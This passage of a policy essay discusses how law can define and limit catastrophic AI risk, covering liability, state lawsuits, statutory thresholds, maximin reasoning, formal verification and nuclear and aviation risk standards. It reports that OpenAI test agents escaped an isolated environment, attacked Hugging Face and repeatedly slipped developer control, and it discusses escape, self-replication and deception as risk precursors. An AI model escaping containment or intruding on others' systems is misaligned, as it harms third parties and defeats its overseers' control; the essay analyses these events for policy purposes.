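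Weil does not claim that private insurance can cover the largest disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an insurer liable for that much would be as judgment-proof as its customer. For harms too large for private insurers, he suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the bill when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American reactor operators must after a nuclear accident. Government would share the cost of still larger catastrophes. Trout (2024) instead proposes that government insure developers itself and charge them compulsory premiums based on their risk, but notes that governments are also judgment-proof if the risk is to humanity's existence.

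Weil also makes an argument that does not depend on anyone being able to pay. Better security, containment and monitoring reduce both small and large accidents, so insurers that demanded them to avoid ordinary claims would also make a catastrophe less likely. His example is a break-in from the week before he published the article.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

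California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit relies on two areas of existing law, neither specific to AI. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that testing without proper safeguards benefits society too little to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online.

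Much of the harm the state alleges is danger, though it also alleges some actual intrusions. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in June its models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

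OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

The suit avoids several of the difficulties in the table. The attorney general acts for the public, so the state does not have to wait for a victim with a ruinous loss. OpenAI is solvent, and nobody seems to dispute whose agents were involved. There are also more than 80 incidents to learn from. The case is therefore good evidence that existing law can apply to a near miss.

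The lawsuit is weaker evidence that existing law can deter a catastrophe. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, the total would be $400,000. The state may be able to prove many more violations, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the civil penalties would still depend on the number of violations, while Weil would have courts consider how much worse the attack could have been.

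The state's request for an injunction may matter more. To grant one, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do differently. An order to keep certain tests off the internet and have someone watch them would be fairly easy to enforce, and a judge could write it without describing safe AI in general.

Other plaintiffs want broader orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. It is hard to see how a judge would decide whether OpenAI had complied or whose values counted. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a requirement that would be easier to apply. That motion is still pending. After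 Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though the July attack may have influenced that decision as much as the motion did.

In November several nonprofit groups sued five AI developers to stop the development of more advanced models. The disaster they fear has not happened, so they need to show some other injury. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A court could accept that injury, but it is very little evidence of how large a danger the next model poses, which a judge would want to know before deciding whether to stop an entire industry.

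### Acting on a risk that nobody can quantify

People who agree that the danger is uncertain can still disagree about how governments should respond. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They regard these estimates as little more than guesses. An insurer can estimate next year's car accidents from last year's, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

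The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, because governments also act on uncertain estimates about pandemics and climate change. He adds that regulators can break the risk into parts and look for precedents for each. AI systems already exceed human ability at some tasks, some have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives an estimate for the whole.

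Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts gives an estimate that may not be useful. If one person puts them at 50%, 30% and 30%, the product is 4.5%. Someone who thinks each figure should be a third as large gets about 0.17%, which is 27 times smaller, and nobody could tell from the precedents which of them was right.

Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. In a large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave an answer that high, depending on the question. Either way, many well-informed people are worried, which is a reason to investigate, though their estimates are still guesses rather than measurements.

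Tokson's main argument applies when a new technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe but nobody can quantify the risk. He recommends the "maximin" strategy, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of not regulating AI is human extinction and the worst outcome of regulating it is slower economic growth, maximin favours regulation.

But regulation has worst cases too. A strict licensing system could leave a few companies or officials in control of a very powerful technology. It could hold back careful developers while a less careful country builds the same system first, or delay a model that would have helped to stop a pandemic. Ramakrishnan notes that publishing a model that can attack computer systems may sometimes help defenders more than attackers, so withholding it could be more dangerous. A policymaker who follows maximin must therefore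 consider the disasters that bad regulation could cause, even if they are less likely than those AI could cause.

Maximin compares policies by their worst possible outcomes, so it favors regulation over inaction only if regulation rules out extinction. Regulation doesn't rule it out if a less careful rival might build the dangerous system anyway. Extinction is then the worst case with or without regulation, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy.

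Maximin has particular trouble with modest laws. Tokson supported SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction, but extinction would have remained possible with the bill in force, so a strict maximin rule gives no reason to prefer it to doing nothing. The bill can sensibly be defended on the ground that it would have made a catastrophe less likely, but that argument compares probabilities, at least roughly, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Tokson himself allows that regulation would be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits, which is also a comparison rather than a worst-case rule.

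The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought this rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome suited only unusual situations. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and must find the possible results of the other options unacceptable. Decisions about AI arguably meet the first and third conditions. The second is doubtful, since people who might live longer because of AI's medical discoveries have good reason to care about more than the minimum.

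Even without maximin, Tokson reasonably claims that a lack of precise numbers is no excuse for ignoring a danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also reasonably claim that a frightening guess does not justify every restriction. Both positions allow rules that impose little burden, are easy to reverse and are likely to produce better evidence.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that legislators who demand strong evidence of a danger before they act may never get it, because much of it is held by companies that need not collect or share it. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. The paper calls for policies that would help governments find out about risks and lists fifteen goals for them, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

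Their argument supports reporting rules more strongly than restrictions. A reporting rule can be useful even if AI turns out to be safe, because officials will learn this and can repeal the rule. It would create paperwork and a risk of leaking secrets, but it would not block a useful medicine or give a rival country the lead. It also counters the temptation to remain ignorant, which liability alone can make worse. A ban on new models would need a much stronger justification, since it could do serious harm if the fears behind it were mistaken.

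California's lawsuit shows why officials might want this information before an accident. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

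## Describing the outcome to avoid and the outcome to want

People who disagree about most of AI policy agree that nobody should use a chatbot to start a pandemic. One could therefore argue that regulators already have a target outcome, which is that no catastrophe happens.

The reply is partly right, because a law can prohibit a bad outcome without describing a good one. People can support a fire code without agreeing on what anyone should do inside the building. But a shared fear of disaster supplies only one of the five elements in the drinking-water example, the value. Someone still has to write the description, which means deciding how much harm counts as a catastrophe, whether it must happen all at once, and how large a part the model must play.

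### Five definitions

Most American texts follow the wording of California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, gives in full. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

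- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording, but it does not count a fall in share value as damage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also excludes share value and adds help with cyber weapons to the definition.

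Anthropic has written its own bill, following a policy framework that recommended a definition in line with California's (Anthropic, 2026). The company has not published the bill, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

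The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", and defines it much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the European market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act sets no threshold in deaths or euros. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to help show compliance, names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

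| Measure | Legal status in early December 2026 | Size of harm | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident involving weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, without losses in share value | As in California |
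| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before a House committee, with a rewrite under way | As in New York | As in California, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft circulated in Congress | As in California | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control, with the risk imminent before government may block a model |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | No figure | Any route, if the risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale |

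Only the Californian and European definitions are legally binding so far. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier safety law in the United States. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may change substantially. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends. The next Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and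 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of its work on AI is still unclear. Another bill may define catastrophic risk more narrowly. In September, Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with two colleagues on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor.

Some of the similar wording in these laws was copied, so it doesn't all reflect independent agreement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, and the sponsor then accepted much of California's text. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New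 York and Illinois laws. The thresholds have also changed. California's vetoed SB 1047 set the property threshold at $500 million, and New York's original bill required 100 serious injuries. Nobody seems to have derived 50 people or $1 billion from anything; legislators needed a number, and most of them found these acceptable.

### Cases at the edge

Suppose a model helps someone release a poison that kills 49 people. The American threshold adds deaths and serious injuries together, so two serious injuries would be enough to cross it. But these laws define catastrophic risk by the harm a developer could have foreseen. If the developer could have foreseen that the poison might kill thousands, the risk was catastrophic however many people died. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the event. California requires a report of harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic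 risk", and lawyers could dispute whether 49 deaths qualify. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control, one injury would be enough to require a report. Under the EU's definition of a serious incident, one death can be enough, however it was caused.

The agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so their escape was not a reportable loss of control under California's law. It might still be reportable if they deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, any loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident.

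Many small harms are harder to fit under a threshold for a single incident. If a model, working without supervision, defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. A court could call that a single incident if one gang ran the whole operation, but if a thousand gangs each used the model separately to steal $2 million, no incident would come near the threshold. The European definition fits this case better, since a fraud that any buyer of the model can repeat is a risk that spreads at scale.

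Without the single-incident rule, though, almost any popular technology would count as a catastrophe. Cars kill around 40,000 Americans a year, and nobody regulates them as a catastrophic risk. The gap that the rule leaves in the definition is probably tolerable, since the victims of the thousand gangs know what they lost and can go to the police or to court.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose influence without an incident, such as a model escaping, or an obvious victim. In this scenario, companies, governments and the media replace people with AI step by step because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Each replacement may be lawful and even popular, but institutions that no longer need people's labour, taxes or approval have less reason to serve them.

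None of the American definitions in the table covers this. The European words "society as a whole" might, but a regulator would struggle to determine how much of the decline each developer's model caused. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a broader 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" comes closer because it includes serious erosions of civil liberties and of competition, although erosion is usually gradual and "incident" suggests a single event.

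The gradual loss of human influence is the strongest counterexample to the idea that everyone agrees on what to avoid. A shareholder might welcome AI taking over a company entirely if its profits doubled. Calling that change a disaster requires a view about how much influence people ought to keep, which is part of a description of a good future. People can agree to avoid sudden mass death without such a description, but they need at least part of one to decide which gradual changes to avoid.

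The last case is a model that adds slightly to an existing danger. Suppose the annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people is 1%, and a new model raises it to 1.1%. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year (0.1% of a million). Yet the developer can point out that ten of every eleven such pandemics would have happened without its model. Has the model "materially" contributed? If ten developers each add a tenth of a percentage point, each can make the same argument, even though together they double the risk.

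California and New York deal with part of the problem by excluding information that is already public in a substantially similar form. Pointers that anyone can find on Wikipedia, like those Guha and colleagues found, therefore don't count against a developer. But the public source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion for information, but its separate clause on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", with no condition on where the public gets it. Once a rival has published a capable model for anyone to download, a developer could argue that the clause doesn't cover the same assistance from its own model.

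### A threshold as a limit on officials

A precise definition can restrain the government as well as developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 that officials could use a power to shut down dangerous models against models they dislike. The worry is plausible because in 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reports. Cato wants the threshold for government action to be as clear-cut as possible, and considers the figures in Anthropic's draft a reasonable attempt. It also wants officials to have to prove their case to a judge, so that developers never have to prove a negative.

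The figures restrain officials less than Cato suggests. Deaths can be counted after a disaster, but an official acting beforehand has to predict them, and one with bad motives can predict more than 50. The list of routes is a better restraint, because it's hard to present a chatbot's political opinions as a biological weapon.

Most of the protection comes from procedure. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first. But the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, and no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's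 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Putting the burden of proof on government is a problem when the developer holds most of the evidence. By the time officials can prove that a danger is imminent, they may be unable to stop it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted officials to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. Trahan's November outline would give officials a similar power.

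Cato's preference also involves a trade-off with coverage. The American definition is clear because it is limited to a single incident, a short list of routes and fixed numbers, but these limits also exclude the thousand gangs and the gradual loss of influence. The European definition is broad enough to cover both, so it leaves officials far more to decide.

### Bans defined by extinction

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A few of their proposals define AGI by its outcome, as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, objects that such a ban could not apply until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

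She accepts that courts use vague definitions all the time. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter makes a tragic mistake, but society survives it. She also expects a ban on AGI to rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and companies would then work as close to the legal limit as their lawyers allowed. She compares them to multinationals that avoid most of their tax while staying just within the law.

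Hernandez would ban precursors instead, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. She offers these as illustrations rather than a draft. Her model is nuclear arms control, which she describes as a set of bright lines: no test explosions of any yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms a distance of 300 kilometres.

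The principle is sound, but the examples don't all come from bans. The quantities of plutonium and uranium are the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimates of how much material might be enough for a bomb. The agency uses them to plan inspections, and a country may lawfully hold far more under safeguards. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never entered into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most important of the agreements, forbids most countries to acquire a "nuclear explosive device" but doesn't define the term. Governments could leave it undefined because they already knew what a bomb was and which materials it needed.

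So precursors work well when people understand how the precursor leads to the harm. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody has shown that a dangerous AI system needs any particular item on Hernandez's list. A model that never replicates, acquires anything or deceives anyone might still do great harm by answering one expert's questions about a virus.

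### Forbidding a risk

Hernandez's main objection also depends on reading the proposed ban as a ban on extinction. The definition she quotes uses the words "could lead", which describe a risk, and laws often forbid creating risks. New York punishes people who recklessly create a grave risk of death, even if no one dies. Even the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which she cites as a law that applies only after harm, covers systems that are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm.

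In 1993 the English Court of Appeal applied such a rule when it upheld a conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to *Legionella* from badly maintained cooling equipment. It was enough for prosecutors to show that the bacteria might have escaped into the street. They did not have to prove that anyone had breathed them in, let alone fallen ill.

The prosecutors could win without a victim because scientists had already established how a cooling tower can make people ill. *Legionella* grows in warm water, cooling towers release droplets, and people who inhale the droplets can get pneumonia. An inspector only had to find out how the museum had maintained its equipment.

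A regulator would need comparable evidence about several steps to support a claim that a model creates a risk of mass death. Testers can find out what the model does after someone bypasses its safeguards. They can also run a controlled trial in which one group of volunteers attempts part of a dangerous task with the model and another attempts it with only books and a search engine. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model helps. It is harder to learn how many obstacles would remain, such as buying equipment or growing a virus, and nobody can measure how many people would try. A regulator could therefore show that a model can help with an attack long before showing how likely an attack is.

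New York's original RAISE bill included such a rule. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk of their own models, which would have given them a reason not to examine that risk closely. The final Act does not include the ban.

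Handing the judgement to outsiders would require methods that others can check, and these are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The lack of such methods is a serious problem for a rule against creating an unreasonable risk, but a smaller one for a rule against releasing a model that fails a specified test.

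### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

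That list of names is a good example of Sunstein's agreement without shared reasons. The signatories can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied, without agreeing on what safe superintelligence would be. The statement specifies who must be persuaded but not what would persuade them.

Before a legislature could enforce this, it would have to decide whose opinion counts as scientific, how large a majority makes a consensus, and whether public support means a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. It would also have to decide which public's support to count, since people in one country would share the risk of what another country approved. These are difficult choices, but governments have made similar ones. They already ask panels of scientists to assess the evidence on climate change and new medicines.

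A bigger difficulty with the ban is that a developer may not learn that a system outperforms all humans until it has built the system. Inspectors would therefore need to look for an earlier sign, such as Hernandez's precursors.

The statement also reverses Cato's burden of proof. Cato would allow a model unless the government can prove that it is dangerous, while the signatories would forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. With so little evidence, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. Much of the dispute about defining catastrophe is about which side should bear that burden.

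### "Aligned" and "beneficial"

Developers often say the outcome they want is "aligned" or "beneficial" AI. These words can express a value, but an inspector can't check a model against them. Eight states are seeking a court order on human values against OpenAI, and a judge would have the same trouble checking compliance with it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel pointed out that an AI system could be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. If someone asks a chatbot for a diet of 600 calories a day, a model that follows instructions writes the diet, while one that protects the user's interests refuses or suggests seeing a doctor. Either model could be called aligned with the user. If the user wants help misleading a customer, the customer's interests matter too,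 and alignment with the user alone is not obviously good.

Gabriel doubted that anyone could find the one true morality and build it into a machine. He thought the better question was which principles people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. In 2023 Anthropic tried a small version of this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants agreed on many rules but divided over whether a model should put the common good above individual liberty. The rules that won broad support overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's own. All the participants came from one country, and it is much easier to agree on rules for a chatbot than on what a system more capable than its users should try to bring about in the world.

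A developer can write down the values it has chosen for a model, and a regulator can then test whether the model follows them. This makes the developer's promise enforceable, but the values themselves could still be wrong.

### A specification that a computer can check

The most ambitious attempt to turn safety into something exact is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio. They propose that a safe system should have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification. In symbols, a strong version of the guarantee would be

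P(the specification holds, given the system and the world model) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest probability of failure that anyone will accept.

In the simplest cases, writing the specification and the world model is ordinary engineering. For a program that controls a chemical tank, the specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, and the world model would consist of equations for heat, flow and the valves. The paper does not require a full account of human values, and a specification can cover just one kind of harm.

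Even a single kind of catastrophic harm is hard to specify. To express "the system never contributes to a pandemic" in mathematics, somebody would have to define "contributes" and build a world model that includes viruses, laboratories and the people who might read the system's answers. A proof covers only the world in the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for such proofs to rule out the most important threats. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will help to build the models, but people would still have to check that the models were accurate.

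The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into the idea, through a programme that Dalrymple designed, and has increasingly directed the work towards general tools for writing and checking specifications. Progress has been faster on software. In a 2025 benchmark, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another, and language models have since become far better at proofs.

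But the researchers gave the models the specifications, and it is easy to write a wrong one even for a trivial program. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a computer can prove that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A programmer would quickly notice that omission, because they know what a sorted list looks like.

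If someone understands a narrow danger well enough to write a formal specification for it, that specification could give a regulator a more exact description than any statute. It would still contain ε, and no proof can determine how small ε should be.

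## How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Two legislators could agree on California's definition of a catastrophe and still disagree about how much risk of one to accept. One might tolerate a 1% chance each year that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths, and the other only a one-in-a-million chance. Even banning the models wouldn't reduce the risk to zero, because people have already downloaded some of them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the harm but don't set an acceptable probability, which regulators of nuclear power and aviation had to do decades ago.

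### Reactors

In the 1950s and 1960s, American officials licensed reactors without calculating how much risk remained. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of defence, because nobody had a method for estimating how likely a serious accident was.

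The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its analysts listed events that could start an accident, then traced what would follow depending on whether each pump, valve or operator did its job. They took failure rates from records of similar equipment. If a valve fails once in 100 attempts, its backup also fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000 attempts.

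A single cause can make several safety systems fail together. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. In March 1979, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted.

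The accident increased the demand for numerical limits on risk. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a trial set, some of them based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 accidents that killed one person each.

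The goals the NRC adopted in 1986 were simpler and left out the extra weight. A plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk", which the agency made measurable with two comparisons. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

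Multiplying these percentages by death rates gives annual probabilities. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 each year, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million.

Engineers can't design reactor parts directly from a neighbour's risk of cancer, so the NRC also needed figures for the reactor itself. It proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, and later endorsed a benchmark of core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Its staff spent years trying to define a "large release" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. The advisory committee was satisfied with the core-damage benchmark and a chance of at most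 one in ten that the containment would fail after core damage. Together these allow one such containment failure in 100,000 years of operation.

None of these numbers is a condition of a licence. Under the 1986 policy, they could not replace the regulations or decide a licensing case on their own. In 1990 the Commission said the calculations were still too uncertain for that, and it saw no need to tie the goals to "adequate protection". The NRC later repeated that they are goals, not limits. Officials use them mainly to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough.

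Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors that took effect on April 29, 2026, also lacks a single binding number for overall risk. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026), and the NRC must find the measures acceptable (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, complains in *Part 53* that the rule never defines "safe enough" and predicts that most applicants will fall back on the established benchmarks.

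Operating experience provides a rough check on the models. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the benchmark of one per 10,000, although the count includes old designs and a single tsunami caused three of the five.

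The American nuclear safety goals would be awkward to copy for AI. They limit the risk to an individual living near a plant, but not the number of people an accident may kill. The NRC also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material when it drafted the goals in 1983, because it had no basis for measuring those risks. That omission would matter for AI because deliberate misuse is one of the main things people fear from it.

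### Aircraft and British factories

Many different failures could prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. Each should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

European aviation guidance explains how regulators set the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure. Earlier airliners had a serious accident about once every million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one every ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse. They assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gives each a limit of about one in a billion flight hours. The American regulation requires only that such failures be "extremely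 improbable", and the number appears in guidance.

Manufacturers don't fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, much as the Reactor Safety Study did. If three independent systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators who study every crash are likely to discover a badly mistaken calculation.

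British regulators use a range instead of a single limit. After an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish its views on tolerable risk, and it did so in 1988. It treated an annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper limit was close to the average risk of dying on the road, and the lower one to the risk of being electrocuted at home. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator still uses both limits.

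Between the two figures, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, it may omit a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, which lets a company omit any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive added a limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should not happen at a single industrial site more than once in 5,000 years. The agency based this limit on the refineries and gas terminals at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where officials had studied the danger in detail and decided how much of it people could be asked to live with. The American AI laws use almost the same number of victims but set no maximum frequency.

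### The benefit-risk test in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would weigh risks against benefits instead of setting a fixed level of acceptable risk. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if they ensured that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Licensed private assessors would apply the test.

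In symbols, a model passes if

p × L < B,

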